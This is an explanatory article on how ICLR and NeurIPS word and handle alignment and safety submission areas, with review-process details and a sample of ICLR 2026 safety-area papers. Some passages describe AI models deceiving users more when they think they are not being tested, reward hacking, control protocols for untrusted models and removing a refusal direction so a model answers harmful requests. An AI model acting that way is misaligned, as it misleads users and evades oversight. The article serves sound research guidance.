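# Alignment and safety as primary submission areas at ICLR and NeurIPS

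## What a primary area is and who decides on a paper

ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) are two of the largest machine learning research conferences. Researchers who want to present work at either one submit a full paper, which other researchers review. On the submission form, the author also chooses a primary area, the one subject category under which the conference files the paper. ICLR offers "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" as one such area (the ICLR safety area, for short), while NeurIPS has changed its wording over the years. Authors can submit a safety paper, meaning one whose main question is how to make AI systems safe or aligned, under the safety area or another area, such as one for language models or reinforcement learning.

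NeurIPS began in 1987. Its attendance grew from 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,400 in 2025, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2026 meeting runs from 6 to 12 December in Sydney, with satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). ICLR first met in 2013, and its fact sheet lists 9,954 participants from 80 countries (ICLR, 2026).

### Why publication there matters

Machine learning researchers publish mostly in conferences, whereas journals are the main form of publication in most sciences. The conference papers go through full peer review, and many never become journal articles. Universities and companies therefore look at a candidate's record at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) when they admit doctoral students or hire researchers. ICLR and NeurIPS accept roughly one paper in four.

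A past acceptance also affects what a researcher may submit next. ICLR's 2027 author guidelines require at least one author of each paper to review three or more other papers. That author must have had a paper accepted at a listed conference or journal. If no author qualifies, ICLR waives the requirement, but each author may be on only one such paper. A newcomer with two papers ready therefore needs an experienced co-author for at least one of them. The rule probably affects safety research more than some older fields, because some safety work appears in blog posts and company reports, which do not count towards the requirement.

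### Four research subjects

The title of the ICLR safety area joins several subjects that have largely separate literatures.

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. For example, a model that learns from human ratings may learn to flatter the raters when the developers wanted it to be accurate. Safety research is broader and covers how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or a system acting against its operators. Many researchers treat alignment as a part of safety.

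Fairness research examines whether a system's errors and decisions harm some groups more than others. A typical question is whether a lending model rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. Privacy research examines how much a model or dataset reveals about individuals and how to limit it. One common method adds random noise during training so that an outsider cannot reliably tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. A reviewer who can check the mathematics of that method may know little about testing a model for deception.

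Conferences also use some of these words for ethical concerns, which a paper on any subject can raise. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks all authors to consider whether their technology could injure people or discriminate against them. Reviewers can flag a paper over safety, privacy or bias. They might well flag a face recognition paper over privacy even if it isn't privacy research. Ethics reviewers then comment on the flagged paper. They can't reject it, but the program chairs can in extreme cases.

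### From abstract to decision

Suppose a doctoral student submits a paper to ICLR 2027 on whether language models behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

The student first registers the title, abstract and authors, by 11 September 2026. Nobody can join the author list after that date. The full paper, at most nine pages of main text, is due on 16 September. The abstract matters because ICLR shows it to reviewers before the full papers are in, so that they can bid, or state which papers they do or don't want to review. These bids and software that compares texts then help decide who reviews each paper.

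Besides the primary area, which concerns a paper's subject, NeurIPS authors choose a track and, within the main track, a contribution type. Each track has its own call, chairs and criteria. The 2026 tracks included the main track, evaluations and datasets, and position papers, and NeurIPS warned in its call for papers that authors could not switch between them later. Reviewers use the contribution type, such as "theory" or "negative results", to interpret the criteria for that paper.

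The program chairs, the few people who run the review process and make the final decisions, can desk reject a paper, which means rejecting it for breaking a rule before anyone has weighed its merits. ICLR (2026) reported 779 desk rejections in its retrospective on that year's reviewing. Some of those papers cited publications that do not exist. Software flagged suspect references, area chairs looked at them, and the program chairs then checked each one by hand.

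Reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. On the NeurIPS form, a reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gives an overall score from 1 to 6, and states their own confidence from 1 to 5. The lowest confidence rating covers papers outside the reviewer's area. A NeurIPS reviewer who feels unqualified should tell the area chair immediately, and the conference may reassign the paper in the first week.

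ICLR released its reviews on 29 October, and authors had until 11 November to respond. During that time they could upload a revised paper, and any logged-in member of the public could comment under their own name. NeurIPS lets authors report new results in their replies but not revise the paper during review. The 2026 reply period ran from 27 July to 3 August, as NeurIPS (2026) explained in its July newsletter.

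An area chair (AC) follows the paper through all of this. The AC is a researcher who oversees the reviews of about a dozen papers, leads the discussion among the reviewers and recommends a decision in a written summary, the meta-review. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced a pilot in which the AC also writes a first meta-review before the authors reply, listing the objections they have to answer. In its handbook, NeurIPS tells ACs to focus on the reviewers' comments more than their scores. It also asks them to correct for bias, because "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't".

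A senior area chair (SAC) oversees a group of ACs, about ten at NeurIPS, and compares their standards so that similar papers meet the same bar whichever AC handles them. This is called calibration. The SAC gives most attention to borderline papers and to cases where the AC disagrees with the reviewers, and then discusses the proposed decisions with the program chairs. ICLR has the same ranks. Its reviewers and ACs were to finish their private discussion on 2 December, and the student should hear the result on 9 December.

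A paper can be accepted despite low reviewer scores or rejected despite high ones. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes both. Many ACs argued for papers that reviewers had disliked, and the program chairs often followed them. Other papers were rejected despite high ratings because the AC found a serious problem after the authors' reply and the SAC judged the evidence convincing. Some authors objected that they could not answer the new criticism. The program chairs replied that another round of responses would have added weeks to the schedule. The decision can therefore depend a good deal on whether the AC knows the subject, particularly when the reviewers disagree.

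### OpenReview and the public record

Both conferences run this process on OpenReview, a website that holds the submitted papers, the reviews and the discussion. Authors, reviewers and chairs need a profile there listing their affiliations and publications, and the conferences use these profiles to find conflicts of interest.

ICLR makes much more of what the site holds public than NeurIPS does. Anyone can read ICLR's anonymous reviews as soon as they come out. After the decisions, ICLR adds the authors' names to every paper, including rejected ones. Withdrawn papers also stay online with their authors named. NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the meta-reviews and the discussion with the authors for accepted papers. A rejected paper stays private unless its authors opt in within two weeks to make it public. Reviewers and chairs remain anonymous at both conferences.

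Outsiders who study safety papers can calculate an area's acceptance rate at ICLR, because they can count both its accepted and rejected papers. They can't do this at NeurIPS, where they see only the accepted papers and the rejected ones whose authors chose to reveal them.

Partway through the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a weakness in OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and ACs for a large subset of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, reset all scores to their values before the authors replied, and gave every paper a new AC, who had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. The program chairs found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. But the final scores for 2026 leave out any changes reviewers made in response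 to the authors, and comparisons with other years have to allow for that.

### The size of the committees

The figures below come from ICLR's fact sheet and the NeurIPS program chairs' 2025 review, which covers only the main track. The last three rows are ratios of these figures. The comparison uses 2025 because NeurIPS's October 2026 newsletter, published after that year's decisions were due, didn't include totals for submissions or committees.

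| | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | 21,575 |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | 20,518 |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | 1,663 |
| Senior area chairs | 71 | 79 | 199 |
| Submissions per area chair | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Area chairs per senior area chair | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Submissions per senior area chair | 163 | 247 | 108 |

ACs have similar loads at the two conferences, but SACs have a heavier load at ICLR. ICLR nearly doubled its number of ACs between 2025 and 2026 but added only eight SACs, so each SAC had about 21 ACs to compare, against eight at NeurIPS. Of ICLR's 19,525 submissions, authors withdrew 5,042 and the program chairs desk rejected 779. ICLR reported accept or reject decisions on 13,763 papers, or about 174 for each SAC. Nobody can read that many papers closely in a few weeks, so consistency at ICLR presumably depends more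 on the ACs.

Growth in submissions also affects how well papers are matched with reviewers and area chairs. NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions in 2020, fewer than half the 2025 number. The program chairs wrote that they had to recruit more first-time area chairs in 2025, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. They gave language models as an example, and much of safety research is at least as new.

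Some of these totals vary with the source. ICLR's retrospective lists 18,054 people who wrote reviews, about 3,600 fewer than the fact sheet's count of reviewers. The desk rejections, withdrawals and decisions in the retrospective add up to 19,584, 59 more than the submissions it reports. For 2025, NeurIPS's fact sheet lists 1,985 ACs and 240 SACs, which may include the committees of other tracks. These differences are too small to change the comparison.

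### What the category could change

The student's choice of primary area takes a few seconds, and it could matter in four ways.

The choice of primary area could change who reads a paper, if the conference uses areas to find reviewers or an area chair (AC). It could also change what those people compare the paper with. For 2026, NeurIPS aimed to give each AC papers from a single subject area. Under such a system, a paper on whether models detect tests might be grouped with fairness audits and defences against misuse if submitted under safety, or with new training methods if submitted under language models.

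Different readers or a different batch of papers alongside it could then raise or lower the paper's chances. A gap between the acceptance rates of two areas would not prove that this had happened, because the papers in one area may be stronger. Finally, the choice of area affects how much safety research gets counted, even if it makes no difference to the decision on the paper. Someone who measures safety research by the ICLR safety area will miss the student's paper if it was submitted under language models, and will include privacy proofs unrelated to alignment.

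## How ICLR and NeurIPS word their safety categories

ICLR and NeurIPS each list their subject areas in the public call for papers and in a menu on the submission form, where authors choose a primary area. The wording of the two lists can differ. ICLR named alignment on its submission forms for 2025 and 2026 but not in its public lists for those years. NeurIPS named safety in its public list every year from 2020 to 2025 but named neither safety nor alignment in its 2026 list.

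The form matters more for a paper's record, but many people see only the public list, and a newcomer may use it to judge whether the conference wants any safety research.

### Where to find the wording

Both conferences keep past calls for papers on their websites, but comparing them by conference year can be misleading. ICLR meets in spring and takes submissions the autumn before, so authors filled in the ICLR 2025 form in September 2024. NeurIPS takes submissions in May for a meeting that December. ICLR's 2026 wording is therefore more than half a year older than NeurIPS's for the same year.

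The options on the submission form may differ from those in the call for papers, and authors cannot see the form's menu until the submission site opens. For the 2025 conference, ICLR opened its site on 13 September 2024, two weeks before abstracts were due, according to its *Call for Papers*. NeurIPS allowed more time for its 2025 conference, from 3 April to 11 May (*Call For Papers 2025*, 2025).

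OpenReview's records are the best evidence of how the submission form was worded in past years. Each submission's record has a "primary_area" field, which holds the text of the option the author chose. In *ICLR 26*, a copy of that year's records, the field for a paper on video understanding reads "applications to computer vision, audio, language, and other modalities".

Each paper's record shows only the primary area chosen for that paper, so recovering the full list of options requires collecting the values from many papers. A dataset of ICLR 2025 decisions on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data, covers about 11,500 papers and contains 21 different areas. An area that no author chose would be missing, but that is unlikely with so many papers.

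NeurIPS is harder to check. ReviewArena, another dataset on Hugging Face, contains 51,529 papers collected from OpenReview in April 2026, covering ICLR from 2020 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2025. It has a column for the primary area, but the column is empty for the NeurIPS 2021 papers on its preview page. NeurIPS used different software, CMT, in 2020 and earlier, and OpenReview has no public NeurIPS reviews from those years.

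ReviewArena also holds only some of the papers. It has about 22,500 from seven years of ICLR, fewer than authors submitted in 2025 and 2026 alone. One paper with a safety label is enough to show that the form offered that option, but the option may have existed even if no paper in the dataset has the label.

A conference's own pages can also conflict, on dates as well as subjects. ICLR's 2027 call for papers lists 18 September 2026 as the abstract deadline, but ICLR has also given the date as 11 September. When the pages conflict, the submission form is the one to follow.

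### ICLR

ICLR's older wording groups five subjects: "societal considerations of representation learning including fairness, safety, privacy, and interpretability, and explainability". Interpretability research studies how a trained model produces its outputs, often by examining its internal workings. Researchers tend to use the closely related term "explainability" for explanations aimed at the people who rely on a model.

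ICLR still uses the older wording. It was on the conference home page in March 2025, under "About Us" (ICLR, 2025), and it also appears in the call for workshops at the 2027 conference, for which proposals were due by 9 October 2026. Workshops are one-day meetings on a single theme, and their organisers choose papers separately from the main conference. People who submit safety papers to the main conference that autumn will see a different description of the subject.

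ICLR's calls for papers list a shorter topic, "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". It was already in the 2024 call, which had a paper deadline in September 2023. ICLR kept the same wording in its calls for 2025, 2026 (*Call for Papers*) and 2027 (ICLR, 2026).

| Conference | Paper deadline | Public topic list | Submission form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" | Unknown |
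| ICLR 2025 | October 2024 | Same as 2024 | "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" |
| ICLR 2026 | September 2025 | Same as 2024 | Same as 2025 |
| ICLR 2027 | September 2026 | Same as 2024 | Unknown |

The form's wording for 2025 comes from the records of individual papers. For example, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which has the highest average score in the Hugging Face dataset of decisions (9.5 out of 10), has a primary area that begins with "alignment".

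Authors submitting to ICLR in September 2024 probably chose from the same 21 areas that appear in the 2025 records. A second copy of those records on Hugging Face, from the review period when papers still had the status "Active", also contains 21 areas. This makes it less likely that ICLR renamed its areas after authors submitted.

ICLR 2025 is the earliest conference whose submission form is known to have named alignment. The 2024 form may have named it too, but its wording is unknown. The 2024 call for papers is not enough to tell, because the 2025 call left out alignment even though that year's form included it. A safety paper from ICLR 2024 whose record still lists its primary area would show how the form worded the category.

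The 2027 form should be easy to check the same way, by opening a few of the public 2027 safety papers on OpenReview and looking at their primary area. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the 2025 and 2026 wording as recent practice than to assume the 2027 form uses it too.

The form and the public list also differed on subjects unrelated to safety. The 2025 form had areas for time series and for "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs", meaning large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The public list had neither, although language models were already a major subject of research. The list's topic "visualization or interpretation of learned representations" appeared on the form as "interpretability and explainable AI".

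The absence of alignment from the list in ICLR's call for papers is weak evidence about ICLR's attitude to alignment research. The list also omits large language models, even though ICLR had a category for them.

ICLR kept its line on societal considerations the same throughout these years, though it edited the list elsewhere. It dropped "sparse coding", a method for representing data with few active elements, from the line on metric and kernel learning in the 2026 call and restored it in the 2027 call.

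ICLR gave no reason in these calls for adding alignment to the form or for leaving it off the list. The 2027 call includes long notes to new and experienced authors about AI tools, the burden on reviewers and the kind of work ICLR hopes to receive, but neither note mentions the subject categories.

### NeurIPS

In 2020, the NeurIPS call for papers listed ten core subjects. The tenth, "Social Aspects of ML", consisted of AI safety, fairness and accountability, and privacy. NeurIPS also published a more detailed list of subject areas that year, with separate entries for "AI Safety"; for fairness, accountability and transparency; and for privacy, anonymity and security.

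The 2020 list is the earliest whose wording is known. It is unclear whether the social aspects area was new that year or NeurIPS had used something similar in 2019.

| Year | Topic in the call for papers | Does it name safety? | Examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "Social Aspects of ML" | Yes, as "AI Safety" | AI Safety; Fairness and Accountability; Privacy |
| 2021 | "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" | Yes, as "AI safety" | AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability |
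| 2022 | Same as 2021 | Yes, as "AI safety" | As in 2021, plus human-AI interaction and ethics |
| 2023 to 2025 | "Social and economic aspects of machine learning" | Yes, as "safety" | fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction, privacy, safety, strategic behavior |
| 2026 | "Socio-technical aspects of AI" and, separately, "Human interaction in AI systems" | No | None |

NeurIPS expanded the area in the first few years, adding interpretability in its *Call For Papers* (2021), then human-AI interaction and ethics in 2022. *Call For Papers* (2023) widened the area's title to include economic aspects, added strategic behavior, and dropped ethics from the examples. Strategic behavior covers how people change what they do when an algorithm makes decisions about them. For example, a loan applicant might open extra accounts to improve a credit score.

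The 2023 revision also shortened "AI safety" to "safety" and moved it from first place to fifth. The move probably means little, because NeurIPS put the twelve topics in alphabetical order that year, and the examples within the social area are nearly alphabetical too.

NeurIPS kept the 2023 wording of the area in *Call For Papers* (2024) and again in the 2025 call. In 2024 it did change the examples for other areas. It added foundation models and LLMs under deep learning, and human-in-the-loop methods, in which people take part in the process, under evaluation.

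NeurIPS's public list for 2024 does not show whether that year's submission form had a separate area for safety. ICLR's form and list differed that year, so NeurIPS's could have too. The primary areas of the accepted 2024 NeurIPS papers on OpenReview would show whether authors could choose safety on its own.

The largest change came with NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026), which lists 21 topics instead of twelve. Health, sustainability, the social sciences, computer vision and language models each have their own line, but the word "safety" appears nowhere in the list.

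The 2026 NeurIPS list also omits fairness, privacy and interpretability, all of which the 2025 list gave as examples. NeurIPS removed nearly all the examples in brackets, and only the line on general machine learning still has an explanation. Safety had only ever appeared in this list as an example within a broader topic, so removing the examples removed it too. Human-AI interaction had also been an example, but a similar subject became its own topic in 2026.

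The new title may also describe some safety research less well. "Socio-technical" usually refers to a technology together with the people and institutions around it. A study of how hospital staff rely on a diagnostic system fits that description, but the student's paper on whether models detect when they are being tested is mainly about the model. The student might reasonably look under language models instead.

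None of this excludes safety papers from NeurIPS. In its 2026 call, NeurIPS describes its topics as "including but not limited to" those listed and welcomes interdisciplinary work that does not fit the existing categories. Irrelevant papers risk desk rejection, but it would be hard to call safety irrelevant when the list is open and NeurIPS named the subject in its call for six years in a row. The more likely problem is that authors have to guess where their papers belong.

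The call links to the 2026 form but does not reproduce its menu, so it is unclear whether the form has a more specific option for safety. The list applies only to the main track. Decisions were due on 24 September 2026, so the records of accepted main-track papers could now show whether such an option exists, if NeurIPS makes the primary area public.

NeurIPS gave no reason for the new wording in the 2026 call or for the changes of 2021 and 2023. The 2021 call does describe other changes in detail, including the move to OpenReview and a new author checklist.

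### Why the categories are hard to compare

The changes in wording affect which subjects belong to the category, most clearly in the case of interpretability. The public list for NeurIPS 2025 placed interpretability under social and economic aspects, together with safety, while the ICLR 2025 form gave it an area separate from safety. A paper that identifies the internal signals a language model produces when it gives a false answer could therefore count towards the broader safety category at NeurIPS but not at ICLR, even if its authors followed the wording closely both times.

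Comparing years at NeurIPS raises a similar problem. The examples under social aspects included interpretability in 2021 but not in 2020. If the area received more papers in 2021, some of the increase could have come from interpretability researchers who now saw their subject listed there. The topic changed after 2025, so a drop in papers under the new title would not show that researchers were submitting less safety work.

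Alignment is even harder to follow by name. NeurIPS did not name it in the social aspects topic in any year from 2020 to 2025, and ICLR did not name it in its calls for 2024 to 2027. The word also has other meanings in machine learning. *Representation Alignment for Generation*, one of the highest-scoring papers at ICLR 2025, is about matching the internal features of an image generator to those of another model. Its primary area was "generative models". A title search for "alignment" would find that paper but miss papers on the goals of AI systems if their titles used other terms.

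## What is filed under the safety category and how to choose an area

Authors submit a wider mix of work to the ICLR safety area than its title suggests. Among 135 public records of ICLR 2026 submissions, 18 list it as their primary area. The largest group of these is about watermarks and copyright, which the title doesn't mention, and only one paper is about training models on human feedback.

### Eighteen papers from ICLR 2026

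The 135 records are the first 100 in one copy of the OpenReview data, 10 from another copy, and 25 late submissions numbered between 25,409 and 25,459. The 18 papers are all those in the safety area, whatever ICLR later decided about them.

This is not a random sample, so the counts are better evidence of which kinds of paper appear than of how common each kind is. Even in a random sample of 18, one paper on a subject would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 27%.

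| Main subject | Papers | Word in the area's title that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks, copyright and image protection | 4 | None, except perhaps "societal considerations" |
| Harmful requests and harmful content | 3 | "safety" |
| Fairness and bias | 3 | "fairness" |
| Privacy and memorisation | 2 | "privacy" |
| Alignment training | 1 | "alignment" |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 1 | "safety" |
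| Adversarial robustness | 1 | "safety", loosely |
| Other | 3 | Varies |

Two of the four papers in the largest group are about watermarks. *Latents-Inv* hides a mark in generated images so the owner can trace them, and uses a secret key to recover the mark if an attacker removes it. *Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment* marks images in databases that AI models consult. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing* alters pictures so other people can't easily edit them with an image generator. *Evading Protections Against Unauthorized Data Usage via Limited Fine-tuning* attacks such defences. It strips the protective changes from pictures, then retrains a marked model on as few as ten generated images until the model loses the mark.

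The papers on harmful content are closer to what most people call AI safety. *Sysformer* adjusts a chatbot's standing instructions to each request, so that it refuses harmful requests without turning down harmless ones. *PSRT* speeds up guard models, which screen requests for harm, by giving them a ready-made chain of reasoning. *ReSafe* makes unsafe images safe while keeping their harmless parts.

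On fairness, *MADGen* looks for groups and traits that image generators under-represent, *PersonBias* tailors bias removal to individual users, and *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* finds that language models tend to write from a mainstream American perspective. The privacy papers are *FedSumUp*, a method for training a shared model without collecting participants' raw data, and *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, which studies how much a model memorises individual training examples.

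Three subjects have one paper each. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues) studies how to train a language model on human feedback without the training becoming unstable or the model exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Games for AI Control* describes the deployment of a model that its operators don't trust as a game between the designer of the safeguards and an adversary. It applies this to programming assistants monitored using a weaker model and limited human help. *Treating Neural Image Compression via Modular Adversarial Optimization* develops tiny changes to a picture that make compression software such as JPEG AI distort it.

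The remaining three are harder to classify. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examines whether AI summaries of public consultations leave out minority views. *SafetyChat* trains assistants to warn people about physical dangers when giving them instructions. *REFLEX-Med* is about explanations that doctors can check, and its authors chose the safety area although ICLR has a separate one for interpretability.

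About six of the 18 are mainly about making AI systems safe or aligned: the three on harmful content, *SafetyChat*, *Games for AI Control* and the paper by He and colleagues. The number depends on how broadly one defines safety. Including every kind of robustness would add the attack on image compression, and including only catastrophic risks might leave just *Games for AI Control*.

### Safety papers in other areas

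None of the other 117 papers appears to be about deception or AI systems acting against their operators. But several deal with security, privacy, fairness or misuse, and could reasonably have gone in the safety area.

Some safety-related papers are in "datasets and benchmarks". *OpenFake* contains about three million real images and almost one million synthetic ones for training software to detect deepfakes. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* compares ways of training a model under fairness requirements. In both cases the authors chose the area that matched what they had built.

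*A Fast, Reliable, and Secure Programming Language for LLM Agents with Code Actions* proposes a language in which AI agents write the code for their actions. It is filed under "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs". Security is only one of the reported advantages, along with speed and reliability, so the language model area seems a sensible choice.

Two papers filed under reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, are also linked to safety. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* looks for behaviour that performs above a minimum level across a range of environments. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses a small amount of feedback to learn what a decision maker wants. Its method resembles alignment training, but specialists in reinforcement learning are probably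 best placed to check it.

One paper submitted under interpretability examines why a very small language model fails at the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. The authors conclude that AI agents should not be used for important work that requires a lot of planning. This is a safety claim, though a one-layer model is weak evidence for it. Most of the paper is about the model's internal workings, so interpretability is a fitting area.

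*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, a privacy paper, was filed under infrastructure. It studies speculative decoding, which speeds up a chatbot by guessing several words ahead and then checking the guesses. An eavesdropper can use the pattern of right and wrong guesses to infer what a user typed. Reviewers need to know how such systems run to judge this attack, and a privacy theorist might not know this.

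Five of the 25 late submissions apply reinforcement learning to computer code, yet all five are filed under "transfer learning, meta learning, and lifelong learning". One of them, *Formal-Lagrangian Policy Optimization*, penalises a model during training for writing code with memory or type errors, which it calls safe reinforcement learning. The five abstracts are so similar in style that they may come from the same people, so they are weak evidence of how authors in general choose an area. But they show that the primary area is sometimes a poor guide to a paper's subject.

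### Choosing a track

An author should choose a track before an area, because NeurIPS doesn't let authors switch tracks later. For 2026, NeurIPS also barred authors from submitting the same paper to two tracks at once, and duplicates risked desk rejection from every track.

When an author splits a project into two papers, NeurIPS's dual-submission rules also allow it to reject both if publishing one would leave too little new in the other. This is a risk in safety research, where a project often produces both a new test and findings from it. If the author sends these to different tracks, each paper needs to be worth publishing on its own.

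Position papers argue for a view, such as that companies should publish the tests they use for deception. The choice between the main track and the evaluations and datasets track is less obvious for safety papers, because so many of them involve testing models. NeurIPS (2026) wrote separate reviewing guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track, with different suggestions for the two kinds of paper.

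One way to choose a track is to ask whether the paper would still matter if someone published a better test next year. If it would, because of what it found out about models, it probably belongs in the main track. If its value lies in other people using the test, the evaluations and datasets track is the better choice. The main track does not require a new method, and in its call NeurIPS encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods that reveals something new about their limitations or behaviour.

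At ICLR, "datasets and benchmarks" is a primary area, so authors face much the same decision when they choose the area.

### Choosing an area

The best way to choose an area is to consider what expertise a reviewer would need to judge the paper's main claim. An author can write the claim in one sentence, list the mistakes that would make it false, and consider which researchers would notice them. The area where those researchers submit their own papers is usually the right one.

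A paper may belong outside the safety area even when concern about AI risk motivated the work. Suppose the introduction discusses the dangers of advanced AI, but the main result is a faster way to compute a model's uncertainty. Reviewers need to check the algorithm rather than the motivation, so someone who works on uncertainty is more useful than someone who works on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

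Some papers filed under safety could also fit another area. *Games for AI Control* uses the mathematics of games with hidden information, so it could arguably have gone under reinforcement learning or learning theory. But its results depend on assumptions about what an untrusted model might do and what its monitors can see, and safety researchers are more likely to have views on whether those assumptions are realistic.

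It helps to look up the primary areas of the closest earlier ICLR papers on OpenReview. If most of them are under interpretability, the people who know the subject are probably in that area too. A few papers are enough, but one alone could mislead, as the odd choices above show.

The public list of NeurIPS 2026 topics has no safety topic, so the same reasoning has to be applied to the other topics. Realistic options include "Language and multimodal language models", "Decision-making, reinforcement learning, and control", "Socio-technical aspects of AI" and "Theory".

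The area is only one influence on who reviews the paper, so even a good choice doesn't guarantee the right readers.

### Choosing a contribution type

Main-track authors at NeurIPS 2026 also chose one of five contribution types, which NeurIPS (2026) introduced to encourage a greater variety of papers. The table summarises what NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to look for in each.

| Type | What reviewers look for | A safety paper it might suit |
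|---|---|---|
| General | Sound methods, well-supported claims and new insight | Most safety papers |
| Theory | Correct proofs and reasonable assumptions, with experiments optional | A proof that a monitoring scheme catches a certain share of attacks |
| Use-Inspired | A design that meets a real need outside the NeurIPS community | A tool for spotting dangerous advice, developed with a poison helpline |
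| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea that one paper can't fully validate | A new way to supervise models more capable than their supervisors |
| Negative Results | A surprising and important failure, with an analysis of it | Evidence that a widely trusted safety test misses the behaviour it targets |

"General" is a fairly low-risk choice for a lot of safety research, because under its guidelines a paper can be original without a new method if it offers new insight by evaluating existing ones. NeurIPS expected most submissions to use this type.

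The types with a higher bar, such as Concept & Feasibility, need more care. The reviewers' guidelines require strong support for the claims in these papers and contrast them with workshop papers, where ideas may be only partly supported. The handbook describes a high-risk idea "with preliminary results", so an author who has read only the handbook might think early evidence is enough and could easily submit too soon.

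A Negative Results paper also has to contradict something people widely believe and analyse the finding through careful experiments or proofs. A failed experiment alone isn't enough, but the paper doesn't have to offer a solution. A proof that an entire class of defences can't work might meet this standard, while one more successful chatbot jailbreak probably wouldn't, because it would surprise few researchers.

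Use-Inspired papers have to start from a need that existed before the research, so a hospital scenario invented to show off a new algorithm would not qualify. Reviewers should accept unusual datasets if the use justifies them, but also expect a comparison with the methods people use now, including those without machine learning.

Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission. Reviewers have to select it on their form to confirm that they have read the matching guidelines. NeurIPS also asks area chairs to check that reviewers apply these guidelines fairly. If a reviewer criticises a Theory paper for its lack of experiments, the authors can point the area chair to the guidelines in their reply.

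### A preference-optimisation method

Preference optimisation trains a model on people's choices between answers. He and colleagues study one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model first learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The trouble is that the language model may find answers that score well but that people wouldn't actually like, which researchers call reward hacking. A common remedy is to maximise

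reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, KL measures how far apart their answers are, and β sets the size of the penalty. A separate rule keeps the training stable by limiting how much π can change from its most recent version, πₜ, in one step. These limits pull the model towards two different reference points, π₀ and πₜ, and He and colleagues study the trade-off between them.

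A paper like this could be submitted under safety, reinforcement learning or language models. Reinforcement learning is the natural choice if the main claim is that training becomes more stable, since specialists would know which older algorithms to compare the method with. Safety makes more sense if the claim is that the model exploits the reward less, because reviewers have to judge whether the tests measure reward hacking. If the paper mainly reports better answers on standard chatbot tests, it belongs under language models.

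A paper submitted to the wrong area may get reasonable reviews that are irrelevant to its aims. Safety reviewers might ask whether the model refuses dangerous requests, even though the method was never meant to change that. Reinforcement learning reviewers might ask for results on simulated robots. Several such requests would suggest that the reviewers expected a different kind of paper.

He and his colleagues chose the safety area. Two of their four reviewers rated their own confidence 2 out of 5, and the average across all four was 2.75. For the 13 other safety-area papers in the sample with recorded scores, average confidence ranged from 3.25 to 3.8. Some reviewers may have been outside their main field, but the mathematics could also have made them cautious. ICLR still accepted the paper.

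At NeurIPS this would normally be a General paper. It would belong under Theory only if its main result were a proof, for example that training converges.

### A test for deceptive behaviour

Suppose the doctoral student has turned the study of test detection into a set of 300 office scenarios. In each one, a language model can complete its task more easily by misleading its user. The student runs every scenario twice, once with hints that it is a test and once without, and finds that several models deceive more often without the hints.

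Deciding what counts as deception is the hardest part. A false statement may be a mistake, so the student needs evidence that the model had the correct information and could use it. The model may also treat the scenario as fiction and play a part. Safety researchers who study deception are the most likely to notice these problems, so the ICLR safety area is the best choice if the main claim is about how models behave.

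"Datasets and benchmarks" would be better if the student mainly wants others to use the scenarios. Reviewers there would probably check whether 300 scenarios are varied enough, whether human judges agree on the labels, and whether the results will still hold once the scenarios leak into training data. The language model area is also possible, but it covers everything from faster inference to mathematical reasoning, so choosing it does little to indicate what expertise the reviewers need.

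If the student picks datasets and benchmarks for a paper that is really about the finding, reviewers may dwell on the number of scenarios and the lack of a public leaderboard, and hardly discuss whether the models were deceptive. If the student picks language models, a typical complaint might be that the paper offers no way to improve the models. If the paper is really a benchmark and the student submits it to the safety area, reviewers could instead ask for a theory of why models deceive, when the student only meant to provide a way to measure deception.

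At NeurIPS, the student chooses a track first. The finding about hints would suit the main track, while a reusable set of scenarios would suit evaluations and datasets. In the main track, General is probably the right type. The student could consider Negative Results if the study showed that a test many developers rely on gives false reassurance, and explained why. A difference between models with and without hints would not be enough if other researchers already expected it.

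### An interpretability study of refusal

Language models learn to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. Suppose researchers look for the internal signal behind these refusals. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and find a consistent difference, which they express as a direction in the space of possible activity. Removing this direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

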